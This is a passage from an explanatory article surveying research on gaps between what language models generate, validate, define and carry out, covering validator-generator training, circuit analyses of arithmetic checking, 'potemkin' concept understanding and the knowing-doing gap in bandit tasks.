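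| Finding a synonym in context | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Trivia | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

On trivia, the validator also got worse, accepting 63.7% of correct answers before training but only 39.8% afterwards. So the model became much more consistent while becoming worse at both answering and checking, which is a stronger case of masking than anything in the arithmetic results for Alpaca. This decline isn't inevitable, since the Llama models in the same study kept roughly the same generator accuracy on trivia and last words.

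#### Rare answers can be right

Perfect correlation may also be the wrong goal. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing, so a good validator should accept both, but a good generator will usually produce the more common term. If the validator's scores matched the generator's probabilities, the medical term would score lower just because it is rarer.

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, address this by correcting for how common an answer is. They ask the model for a correct answer and, in a separate prompt, for an incorrect one:

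adjusted score = log P(answer, when asked for a correct one) − log P(answer, when asked for an incorrect one)

Suppose a model asked to name a noble gas says "helium" with probability 0.4 and "oganesson", a very rare element, with probability 0.002. When the prompt asks for a wrong answer instead, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.0001. Each element is 20 times as likely under the first prompt as under the second, so both get the same adjusted score of about 3.0. If the score were the raw probability, helium's would be 200 times higher than oganesson's.

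The correction can shrink the gap without any training. For one request to write an email with at least ten placeholders, a simpler version of the correction raised the correlation from −0.24 to 0.64. Part of the apparent inconsistency came from comparing how common a response was with whether it was correct.

The new training method, FLORA, also reverses the direction of RankAlign, so that the generator learns from the validator. Rodriguez and colleagues used it on tasks where the validator was better than the generator. On Python programming with Gemma 4 31B, the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.76. The chance that the generator ranked a working program above a faulty one rose from 73% to 94%, and the validator also became more accurate. Unlike consistency fine-tuning, FLORA uses some answers already labelled right or wrong. Training on the labels alone raised the ranking figure to about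 85% but the correlation to only 0.29, so the labels don't account for the whole improvement.

These results suggest that training for agreement does less harm when the weaker role learns from the stronger one and known answers constrain both. But the researchers scored fixed lists of responses, so they did not show that the model would write better programs.

### Judging an explanation

Checking an answer, even reliably, reveals little about how the model produced it. A validator could approve 27 + 48 = 75 because the last digit is right, in which case it would also approve 85. The generator may have reached 75 in a completely different way, and only comparing the circuits that compute and check sums could show whether they share any steps. Explaining a method is more demanding because the model has to describe steps that would also give the right answer on other sums.

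Some of the checks by Mancoridis and Hitzig come closer to this by asking models to judge their own explanations. The model writes an answer using a particular kind of reasoning and is later asked whether the answer uses that kind of reasoning. The figures are averages over all ten models, and guessing would score 50%.

| What the model has to write | How often it later agrees |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, correct reasoning | 83% |
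| Correct answer, wrong reasoning | 79% |
| Wrong answer, wrong reasoning | 90% |
| Correct answer, incomplete reasoning | 46% |

The models had most trouble with incomplete reasoning. In the prompt's example, 11 is prime because it "isn't divisible by 2 or 3", which is also true of 25, even though 25 isn't prime. GPT-5 also had trouble with wrong reasoning, where it agreed with its own description only 47% of the time. A disagreement can mean that the model didn't detect a flaw or that it didn't include one.

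These checks assess whether an explanation is right about the task, so Claude's false claim that it added numbers by carrying the 1 would still pass as correct reasoning. Rewarding a model for approving its own explanations could therefore make it more confident in a false account of how it works. Self-CTRL, a training method from 2026, instead rewards explanations for how well they predict the model's behaviour.

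## Where a model computes a sum and where it checks one

A model that approves a wrong answer to 27 + 48 may be unable to do the sum, or it may do the sum correctly as it reads the question but not use the result when it judges the answer. GV-consistency doesn't distinguish these cases. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) examined the internal computations of four small models and found that they could do the sums but hardly used the results to check answers.

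### Sums with planted errors

The researchers wrote eight templates for short word problems with worked solutions. In a typical problem, Jane has 5 apples and buys 8 more. The solution contains the equation 5 + 8 = 13 and the answer that Jane has 13 apples. The prompt ends just before the verdict, and the model has to complete it with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". Names, objects and numbers vary, but every problem involves adding two single-digit numbers to get a two-digit result.

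To plant an error, the researchers replaced either the result of the sum or the final answer with another number from 10 to 19. They made 6,000 pairs of prompts for each template and each type of error. Only one prompt in each pair contains the error, and a model gets the pair right only if it judges both prompts correctly. Always answering "valid" would score 0%, and picking a verdict at random would score 25%.

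The team later put the same wrong number in both places, so that 5 + 8 = 16 is followed by "Jane has 16 apples". The last column shows how the models did on these double errors.

| Model | Error in the sum | Error in the final answer | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
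| Phi-3-Mini-3.8B | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

The sums in the double errors were easy for all four models, which gave the right result every time they had to complete an equation such as "5 + 8 =" themselves. Yet the math-trained Qwen model, which detected nearly all single errors, missed nearly all double errors.

### A check that compares two numbers

These scores make sense if the models check whether the two numbers in the solution match, and not whether the sum is right.

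| Sum in the solution | Final answer | Correct verdict | Verdict from comparing the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 13 | 13 apples | valid | valid |
| 5 + 8 = 16 | 13 apples | invalid | invalid |
| 5 + 8 = 13 | 16 apples | invalid | invalid |
| 5 + 8 = 16 | 16 apples | invalid | valid |

To see whether the models really work this way, Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the circuit that produces the verdict. Ordinary activation patching would need a separate run for each connection, and the smaller Qwen models have 84,715 connections at every token position. The team therefore used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every connection from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass calculates how sensitive the output is to a small change at each point in the model. For a single number in the activations, the estimate is

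effect ≈ (value with the error − value without it) × sensitivity

The output here is the gap between the model's scores for "invalid" and "valid". If a value is 2.0 with the error and 0.5 without it, and the sensitivity is 0.4, the estimated effect on the gap is 0.6. This is only an approximation because it assumes the sensitivity stays the same over the whole change.

For each template, the researchers ranked the connections by the size of their effect and added them in that order, 20 at a time, until the circuit reproduced 99 to 101% of the full model's gap. This took between 100 and 900 connections, fewer than 0.1% of the total. They then looked for connections that recur across templates, since a circuit that works for only one wording is weak evidence of how the model checks in general. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, 53 connections appeared in all eight circuits for errors in the final answer, and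 these alone reproduced almost the whole gap. Of the 53, 49 also belonged to the circuit for errors in the sum, so the model seems to detect both types of error in much the same way.

Most of the connections were in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer. They include attention heads that respond to matching digits, which the team calls consistency heads. Qwen reads 13 as two tokens, "1" and "3". If the sum gives 16 and the final answer is 13, one such head links the two 1s strongly but not the 6 and the 3. If both numbers are 16, or both are 13, it links both pairs of digits. The head's activity therefore shows whether the numbers agree, but not whether they are right. Other heads respond to digits that differ.

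To test the role of these consistency heads, the researchers changed two to six of them, depending on the model. While the model processed a solution with a double error, they replaced the heads' attention patterns with patterns from a solution where only the sum was wrong, amplified more than threefold. All four models became much better at rejecting double errors.

However, the patched models had not started to check the arithmetic. Their new patterns came from a solution in which the numbers disagreed, so they reacted to a mismatch that wasn't in the text. The result is good evidence that the heads influence the verdict. All six consistency heads in Qwen-2.5-1.5B are in layers 12 and 13, but none of the randomly chosen heads used for comparison are, so amplifying other heads in those two layers would have been a stricter control.

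### The result comes too late

Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that a model can compute 5 + 8 = 13 yet fail to detect the incorrect 16 because the correct result isn't available when the model does the check. They traced a separate circuit for computing the sum and found it mostly in the higher layers, above the layers that do the checking. They also trained linear probes to read the correct result from the activations while the model processed a double error. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, the probes succeeded only in the higher ones.

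An attention head in layer 12 can only use what the layers below it have produced, even at earlier positions in the text. It therefore can't use a result that first appears in layer 20, even though the model reads the equation several words before it reaches the final answer. The model could avoid this limit by writing "13" before its verdict, because the number would then be a token that every layer can use.

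#### Moving the result

The team tested this explanation by moving the result to where the check could use it. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they took the activation from layer 22 at the first digit of the stated result and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. If the text incorrectly states 16 instead of 13, the model presumably predicts a 3 as the next digit when it reaches the "1". The early layers would then receive a trace of this 3 together with the 6 in the text.

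Accuracy on double errors rose from 12% to roughly 93%. Accuracy on solutions where only the sum was wrong didn't fall much, which suggests that the addition supplied missing information without erasing what was there. The math-trained Qwen model and Phi-3-Mini also improved a lot. Llama improved only modestly, which the researchers attribute to the simplicity of their method. Llama also reads a number like 13 as a single token, so it never predicts the second digit separately from the first.

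The repair is stronger evidence than the probes. The probes showed only that a model with poor checking also has its results in late layers, and the two facts might have been unrelated. In the repair, the researchers moved one activation without changing the model's weights or the text, and most of the errors became detectable. The model must therefore be able to use a correct result for checking if it gets one early enough.

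The repaired model may still be comparing numbers on the surface, one of which is now correct, so the experiment doesn't show that it checks sums in a new way. Bertolazzi and colleagues also don't report adding the result of a different sum. If they had moved a "12" from another problem and the model had then rejected a correct 13, this would have shown that the model was responding to the number itself and not to some general signal that something is wrong.

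Timing may also be only part of the explanation. Phi-3-Mini's middle layers contained the most information about the correct result, and the model was the best at detecting double errors, as one would expect. But the probes also had moderate success in the middle layers of the math-trained Qwen model, which was the worst at detecting double errors. Perhaps its matching of numbers worked so well on single errors that training never led it to use anything else.

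#### How far the finding extends

The largest of the four models has 3.8 billion parameters, and all the sums are of the easiest kind. Bertolazzi and colleagues narrowed their claim accordingly. In an earlier abstract, they wrote that the separation seems to explain why "current" models struggle to detect errors, but they changed "current" to "smaller-sized" in the published version. The models also had to give their verdict in one forward pass. A model that redoes the sum in writing before judging it can avoid the problem, so the finding provides little evidence about reasoning models that check their work at length.

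The circuits may be incomplete. The researchers searched for them only on prompts that the models had judged correctly, and a circuit that explains a model's correct answers may not explain its errors. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, using GPT-2 small and sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", where the next word should be "Anna". Under one standard test, four published or automatically extracted circuits made the same choice as the model on at least 97% of the sentences it got right, but on only 11 to 42% of those it got wrong. When Zhang and colleagues restored some attention heads that the best-known circuit leaves out, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, with almost no loss of agreement on correct answers.

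This concern applies more to the map of the checking circuit than to the main conclusion. The double errors and the repair tested the models' failures directly, and neither depends on having found every connection.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) supports the part about timing in a different model. Sun and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B add three-digit numbers and chose a set of problems on which half of its answers were wrong. In the last few of the model's 26 layers, probes could read the correct first digit of the sum with over 90% accuracy, even though the model often output a different one. The probes were probably not doing the addition themselves, because the digits of the two inputs were already readable in layer 5, where a probe that could add would also have succeeded. Sun and colleagues think the late layers hold partial, noisy information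 about the right answer, which the model doesn't fully use.

They also trained probes to predict whether an answer would be wrong, again with over 90% accuracy. When they used such probes to flag doubtful steps in written solutions and had the model redo those steps, it corrected up to 11% of its wrong steps without making any correct step wrong. So an external probe can sometimes use what a model has computed to catch errors that the model misses.

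### Do calculating and explaining use separate circuits?

If models compute and check sums in different places, they might also solve and explain them in different places. The closest evidence comes from *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026), which extracted circuits for ten tasks in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Some tasks required calculation, such as 2 × 12 + 3, and others tested knowledge of language, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". The study used a refined version of edge attribution patching to find the circuits and kept the top 2.5% of connections.

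None of the tasks requires an explanation, but one comes fairly close because the model has to name the part of an expression to calculate first. For 6 + 2 × 5, the answer is 2 × 5. This is the first step of the textbook procedure, and the model can name it without calculating anything.

The researchers then tested whether the circuit for one task could do another. They ran the model on the new task but kept only the circuit's connections intact, and fed all the others activations from a different problem. They scored the result much as in activation patching, so 1 means that the circuit restores the full model's preference for the right answer and 0 means that it restores none of it. These are some of the results for Qwen3-8B:

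| Circuit taken from | Calculating | Naming the first step | Choosing "is" or "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.01 |
| Naming the first step | 0.24 | 0.57 | −0.06 |
| Spelling out an expression in words | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Choosing "is" or "are" | 0.24 | 0.31 | 1.13 |

The circuit for calculating was useless for grammar, and Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language rely on largely separate circuits. How a problem was written mattered much less. The calculation circuit scored 0.53 on the same kind of problem written in number words, compared with 0.57 for that task's own circuit.

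Naming the first step doesn't seem to be part of how the model calculates. The circuit for naming that step restored only 0.24 of the preference in calculation, no more than the grammar circuit did. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may compute several terms at once or rely on a collection of heuristics, rather than parse an expression step by step before calculating. If so, the explanation "first I multiplied 2 by 5" would be no more faithful than Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1.

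The results don't show a clean division, however. The circuit for spelling out an expression involves no calculation, yet it restored 0.48 of the preference in calculation, compared with 0.60 for the calculation circuit. This overlap shrank when the researchers kept only as many connections as each task needed, so it depends partly on where one draws a circuit's boundary. The main scores also cover only the answer's first token, such as the "2" in "2 × 5". When the researchers scored the whole expression, most of the language circuits did worse at naming the first step.

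Separate circuits need not lead to contradictions either. Qwen3-8B named the first step correctly every time and got 91% of the calculations right. Checking failed in the small models because the check had no access to the result, and the October study doesn't test whether an explanation can draw on the steps of a calculation. The closest thing to such a test is the work by Atkinson and colleagues, whose models described their learned preferences better when those preferences were stored in earlier layers.

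## Defining a concept correctly and misapplying it

In an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o explained this scheme correctly but misapplied it when completing a four-line poem. The first line ended in "out", and GPT-4o chose "soft" to end the third. When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered no.

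GPT-4o therefore had enough information about how the words sound. It may have matched the wrong lines, which end in "frost" and "lost", since both words sound a little like "soft". The example is roughly the reverse of the Generative AI Paradox, in which models write well but misjudge what they have written.

The researchers call such failures potemkins, after Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them. A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it doesn't understand the concept but correctly answers questions that would prove understanding in a person.

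### Why an exam may not test a model

An exam contains a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask about a subject. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams still work on people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will keep getting haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question can expose the mistake.

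To make this precise, they define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that assigns 1 to every text that counts as valid and 0 to every text that doesn't. The texts can be definitions or examples. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of all interpretations that a person might have. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of texts for which the following holds:

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(x) = *f*\*(x) for every x in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

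A person who gets all the keystone questions right must understand the concept. Suppose people misunderstood haiku in only two ways, and a model misunderstood it in a third way that no person does. The table shows which poems would count as haiku under each misunderstanding.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 4-6-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | no |
| Person who expects 5-8-5 | no | yes | no |
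| Person who accepts any three short lines | yes | yes | yes |
| Model | yes | no | yes |

Among people, only those who understand haiku reject the 5-8-5 poem, so this poem is a keystone by itself. The model rejects it but wrongly accepts the 4-6-4 poem. An examiner who asked only about the 5-8-5 poem would conclude that the model understands haiku.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are valid tests for models if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations. A weaker condition would be enough, namely that models have no misunderstandings that people lack. If this condition fails, a high exam score still predicts how well a model will answer similar questions, but may not predict how well it will use the concept elsewhere.

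The framework makes little allowance for slips. A person who miscounts the syllables of one poem has, under the framework, an interpretation that differs from *f*\*, yet few people would say this person doesn't understand haiku. The framework also assigns each text a single fixed value under a given interpretation. GPT-4o treated "soft" as a valid rhyme when it wrote the poem and as an invalid one when asked, so no single *f* describes both responses.

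### Thirty-two concepts

The researchers used definitions as their keystones, on the assumption that a person who can clearly define a concept can also use it. They chose 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases, and had seven models define each one. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and found 94.2% correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three kinds of task:

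- In classification, they judged whether something was an example of the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and psychologists labelled them.
- In generation, they wrote an example that met extra conditions, such as a haiku about friendship that contains the word "shield".
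- In editing, they changed an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. For instance, they might add a line to a Reddit post to make its author show the sunk cost fallacy, which means continuing with something only because of what one has already put into it.

The potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers on concepts that the model has defined correctly:

potemkin rate = wrong answers / all answers

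For classification, the researchers double this figure so that guessing, which would be wrong half the time, scores 1. The average rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. (The conference version of the paper gives 0.44 for classification in one table, which must be a mistake, because every model in that table scored higher.) A rate of 0.55 means that about 27.5% of the classifications were wrong, while a rate of 0.40 means that 40% of the generated examples were wrong. Classification had the highest rate despite having the fewest errors, because the rate measures errors relative to guessing.

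Of the seven models, Qwen2-VL had the highest rates for classification (0.66) and generation (0.62). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest for generation (0.23) and editing (0.29). DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model, had the lowest rate for classification (0.47) but tied with Qwen2-VL for the highest for editing (0.52).

The rates also varied a great deal between fields. These are simple averages over the seven models:

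| Field | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Game theory | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Psychological biases | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

Models usually failed to construct a game with the required properties but could usually write a text that showed the required biases. Each model generated only one example per concept, so the figures for individual models are rough. For instance, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL scored 1.00 on generation in game theory, meaning they failed every time, but they were tested on at most nine concepts. The overall rate for editing mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edits.

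These results are strong evidence that a correct definition didn't guarantee correct use in these models. It is harder to tell whether the models were more likely to use a concept correctly when they had defined it correctly, because they gave only about 13 wrong definitions in total, too few for a useful comparison. Because so few definitions were wrong, the potemkin rate is also almost the same as the models' ordinary error rate on these tasks.

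### Do models contradict themselves?

A model might misapply a concept because it has a consistent but slightly wrong idea of it, or because it applies the concept inconsistently. To distinguish these two causes, the researchers asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed the model each text it had written and asked whether it was an example. The incoherence score is twice the share of cases in which the model's verdict didn't match what it had been asked to write, so 0 means perfect consistency and 1 is what random guessing would produce.

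This is GV-consistency turned upside down:

incoherence = 2 × (1 − GV-consistency)

The average was 0.22, which corresponds to a GV-consistency of 89%. GPT-4o had the highest score, 0.64, which corresponds to 68%. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, slightly worse than guessing.

The second test was automated and can be applied to many subjects. It starts with a question from MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions. If the model answers correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them and grades its own answers. To catch a grader that approves everything, the researchers also had the model introduce a subtle error into each answer and grade the altered version. The score is again double the share of grades that were not the expected ones, so the average score of 0.62 means that 31% of the grades were unexpected.

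In one example, a model correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people, in which the first person's father's grandfather was the brother of the second person's mother's grandfather, and answered that the two were third cousins. This answer is correct because they share great-great-grandparents, but the model rejected it when acting as grader.

Mancoridis and colleagues describe the automated rate as a lower bound because if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong, while a wrong answer that the model approves goes uncounted. But the lower bound on how often the model made a mistake would be 31%, not the doubled figure of 62%. Some unexpected grades may also have causes other than misunderstanding the concept. The grader had to reject any answer that wasn't completely correct in both its conclusion and its reasoning,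 so it could reject a correct conclusion for a minor flaw in the explanation. The model could also have failed to introduce a real error when asked to, and it would then be right to approve the altered answer.

The table compares the two self-checks with the results for classification. The researchers didn't include o1-mini and o3-mini in the main benchmark.

| Model | Incoherence | Automated rate | Classification rate |
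|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 0.66 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 | – |

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that potemkins come from incoherence as well as from misunderstood concepts. Its table suggests that incoherence isn't the main cause. GPT-4o and Claude were by far the most incoherent, yet their potemkin rates were below average on all three benchmark tasks. Gemini rarely contradicted itself about its own examples but still got 27% of classifications wrong. It may have consistently misunderstood some concepts, or it may have written simple examples that were easy to recognize.

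The reasoning models were more coherent than most others but did no better on the automated test, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3. Models that reason at length may find more reasons to reject an answer. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, found a similar pattern in newer models. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a wrong version of each by deleting a phrase or replacing key words. Most of the five models, which included GPT-5.2, detected the wrong versions well but also rejected many correct ones, sometimes for invented reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to be too lenient instead. Explicit reasoning didn't consistently improve the models' judgments.

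### Is a definition a fair test?

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, objects that definitions were never keystones for people, meaning that a correct definition never proved understanding. Students memorize definitions to pass exams without understanding them, and many people can recognize or produce examples of something they can't define. A model that can define a concept but not use it may therefore be failing in a way that people do too. The post also notes that the researchers it criticizes offer no way to prove that a given set of questions is a keystone set.

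Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that one might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until the student has applied it a few times. They therefore simulated larger keystone sets, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications, and counted a concept as understood if the model then got ten more classifications right. The share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with a definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications. The researchers call this gain modest, but the share doubled, and the criterion is strict, since a model with a steady accuracy of 90% would get ten in a row right only 35% of the time. Still, even the larger keystone sets often failed to predict the model's later answers.

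Part of the disagreement is about what understanding is. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, distinguish accounts that equate understanding with good performance from accounts that treat performance only as evidence of something inside the system. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up past measurements in a table and is right 83% of the time. The other uses the formula ½ × g × t², which ignores air resistance, and is right 76% of the time. The first program understands falling better if understanding is judged by performance, but the second does if it is judged by internal structure, because the formula represents how distance depends on time.

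A memorized definition is like an entry in the table. On a performance-based account, a model that can define haiku and classify most of them correctly has partial understanding, and the potemkin rate measures how much is missing. On a structural account, the definition and the errors don't settle whether the model understands haiku. That would require examining the model's internals, which the potemkin study didn't attempt. On either account, the study gives reason not to assume that a model that defines a concept correctly will also apply it correctly.

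#### Harder tasks

Some of the tasks demand much more than the definition does. In a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, the players choose their actions at random with certain probabilities, and neither can do better by changing. A model that can define this might have to invent a game in which player 1 takes the first action with a probability of 0.3. For this to be an equilibrium, player 2's two actions must be equally good on average. Player 2's payoffs could be 8 and 1 if player 1 takes the first action, and 1 and 4 if player 1 takes the second:

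0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.1

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1

Someone who knew the definition might still need a pencil and some algebra to find such numbers. This may explain why the models did so badly at generation in game theory.

For the literary techniques, the researchers randomly chose a theme, a formal requirement and a required word. Some combinations suit a technique badly. An anapest, for example, has only three syllables, which leaves little room for a dialogue about friendship. A good example of the technique could presumably still fail for breaking one of these conditions.

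Other failures are harder to excuse. One model offered "glow" and "leather" when asked for a slant rhyme, in which the sounds are similar but not identical. Another, asked to add a line that showed the sunk cost fallacy, wrote that the speaker didn't want to waste any more time arguing, which is close to the opposite of the fallacy. More than a quarter of the answers to classification questions were also wrong, even though those questions don't require constructing anything.

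A definition also rarely includes a method for applying it. The rule for ABAB specifies which lines must rhyme but not how to find a suitable word. Models also fail to carry out algorithms they have just stated step by step, but that is a different failure because the algorithm includes the method.

#### No human scores

Mancoridis and colleagues claim that no person would combine answers as the models did, but they didn't give people the same items. To answer the worry that people would fail too, they rely on examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. The examples are persuasive, but the researchers picked them for that purpose, so they don't show how people would do on the rest of the items.

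A human comparison would be most useful for the Reddit posts, where the models made the most classification errors. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority view became the label. A label could therefore rest on a two-to-one vote, in which case a model marked wrong agreed with one of the experts. The models' 65% would look poor if people scored 90% on these posts, but ordinary if they scored 70%.

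The LessWrong post's author also regrets the lack of human scores, but guesses that people would make fewer errors than the models. The researchers doubled only the classification rate, so the error rates for generation and editing are 40%. The post's author goes too far by halving all three rates, to 28%, 20% and 20%, on the suspicion that the researchers doubled them to make them look bigger.

Results from the text game *HERO'S JOURNEY* suggest that stating a rule and using it are more closely linked in people than in models. However, few people took part, and they had to discover the rule rather than recall a definition.

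### Newer models

The potemkin benchmark tested models from 2024 and early 2025. No one appears to have published results for its 32 concepts on newer models, so it is unknown how the potemkin rates have changed. In 2026, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that ten newer models accepted 94% of their own examples, compared with 89% agreement in the earlier incoherence test. But the consistent answer in the newer test was always "yes", so the higher figure may not reflect an improvement.

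The closest follow-up, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *PotARCin* added five tests of the same rule, in which the model has to write the rule as a program, judge whether five pairs follow it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

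The models solved 63 to 89% of the 400 puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five additional tests on only 21 to 58%. Some of this drop is expected, since a model with a 90% chance of passing each test independently would pass all five 59% of the time. On 50 new puzzles the team made by hand, the models passed all five tests 1 to 8% of the time.

Writing the rule was among the hardest tests, whereas defining a concept was by far the easiest task in the 2025 benchmark. This is probably because a model can recall the definition of a haiku but has to work out the rule of a puzzle. A correct program is therefore better evidence of understanding than a memorized definition, and it makes a later mistake more surprising.

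Beger and colleagues looked for such mistakes by comparing each correct program with the model's responses on other tests. When a response was wrong, it agreed with the program only 21.1% of the time. They regard this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. However, a correct program and a wrong response will almost always disagree, because they can agree only if the program fails on that test. The low figure confirms that such contradictions happen but doesn't measure how often they happen.

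The models also had to infer the rule again in every test, so some contradictions may come from solving the same puzzle differently on different attempts. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were the same. To measure the effect of varying the tests, the team took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five. Giving it each of the five tests once produced at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while giving it a single test five times did so in 20.2%. Repetition alone would therefore account for most of these failures, with inconsistency between different uses of a rule adding about five percentage points.

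Repeating the questions would also be a useful control for the original benchmark. If GPT-4o completed the ABAB poem correctly in nine attempts out of ten, "soft" would be an occasional error, but if it failed nearly every time, there would be much clearer evidence of a disconnect between how it explains the rhyme scheme and how it writes.

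## Knowing the procedure and failing to carry it out

An algorithm, unlike a definition, specifies what to do at every step. Yet models sometimes state an algorithm, work out what it requires and then do something else. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between knowing a procedure and carrying it out with a bandit problem. The model sees several coloured buttons. Each press gives a random reward, and each button has its own average reward, which the model isn't told. The model has to collect as much reward as possible in 50 presses. If it keeps pressing the button that has given the best rewards so far, it may never discover a better one, but trying other buttons may reduce its total reward.

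### A rule for choosing buttons

The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule balances the two by adding a bonus to each button's average:

UCB value = average reward + √(2 × ln t / n)

Here *t* is the total number of presses so far, *n* is the number of times the player has pressed this button, and ln is the natural logarithm. The player always presses the button with the highest value. Suppose that these are the results after ten presses:

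| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | UCB value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 6 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.78 |
| Red | 3 | 0.60 | 1.24 | 1.84 |
| Blue | 1 | 0.20 | 2.15 | 2.35 |

The rule selects blue, even though blue has the lowest average, because a single press is little evidence. If blue gives 0.20 again, its value drops to 1.75 and red then has the highest value, 1.86. A button that the player has never pressed has an infinite value, so a player following the rule presses every button once before comparing averages.

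Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, played 64 games. Before each press, it had to write down the UCB rule, calculate every button's value and choose accordingly. The researchers counted a calculation as correct if it gave the right button the highest value, even if the numbers were off. By this standard, Gemma was right 87% of the time (an appendix gives 89%). But after a correct calculation, it pressed the right button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made what the researchers call a greedy choice, the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The introduction gives 64%, perhaps because the two figures are shares of different totals.)

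Once a player has tried every button, the best one it has tried is the best one overall, and the researchers would count pressing it as correct rather than greedy. Every greedy choice must therefore have come while at least one button was still untried. So Gemma mostly failed at one part of the rule, trying every button once. When the researchers had it try all the buttons at the start of each game, it did almost as well as a program that follows UCB.

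The 87% is also less impressive than it sounds, because while a button is untried, the model presumably only has to give it an infinite value to be marked correct, whatever the other numbers are. In the published example, Gemma had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It calculated both values wrong but correctly gave the untried buttons an infinite value, and noted that it would explore them later. It then wrote that green had the highest value and pressed green.

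In this example, Gemma's press matched the conclusion of its working, but that conclusion contradicted the values just above it. In Claude Sonnet 4's errors on logic problems, by contrast, every written step was correct. One example can't show how often Gemma's working contradicted itself. The researchers could find out by giving Gemma its own list of values in a new conversation and asking only which is highest.

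### What the training changed

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two smaller Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models wrote brief reasoning before each press, and their training reward was mainly the reward from the button they pressed. Regret, which is the reward a player loses by not always pressing the best button, fell for both models.

The smaller model also explored more after training. The share of the ten buttons it tried fell at first but had risen by about 12 points by the end of training. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share from 50% to 70%. Before training, the model also tended to press whichever button appeared most often in the game's history, even if another had given a higher reward. Training cut such presses from 70% to 35% when the history contained few repetitions, but they remained common when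 it contained many.

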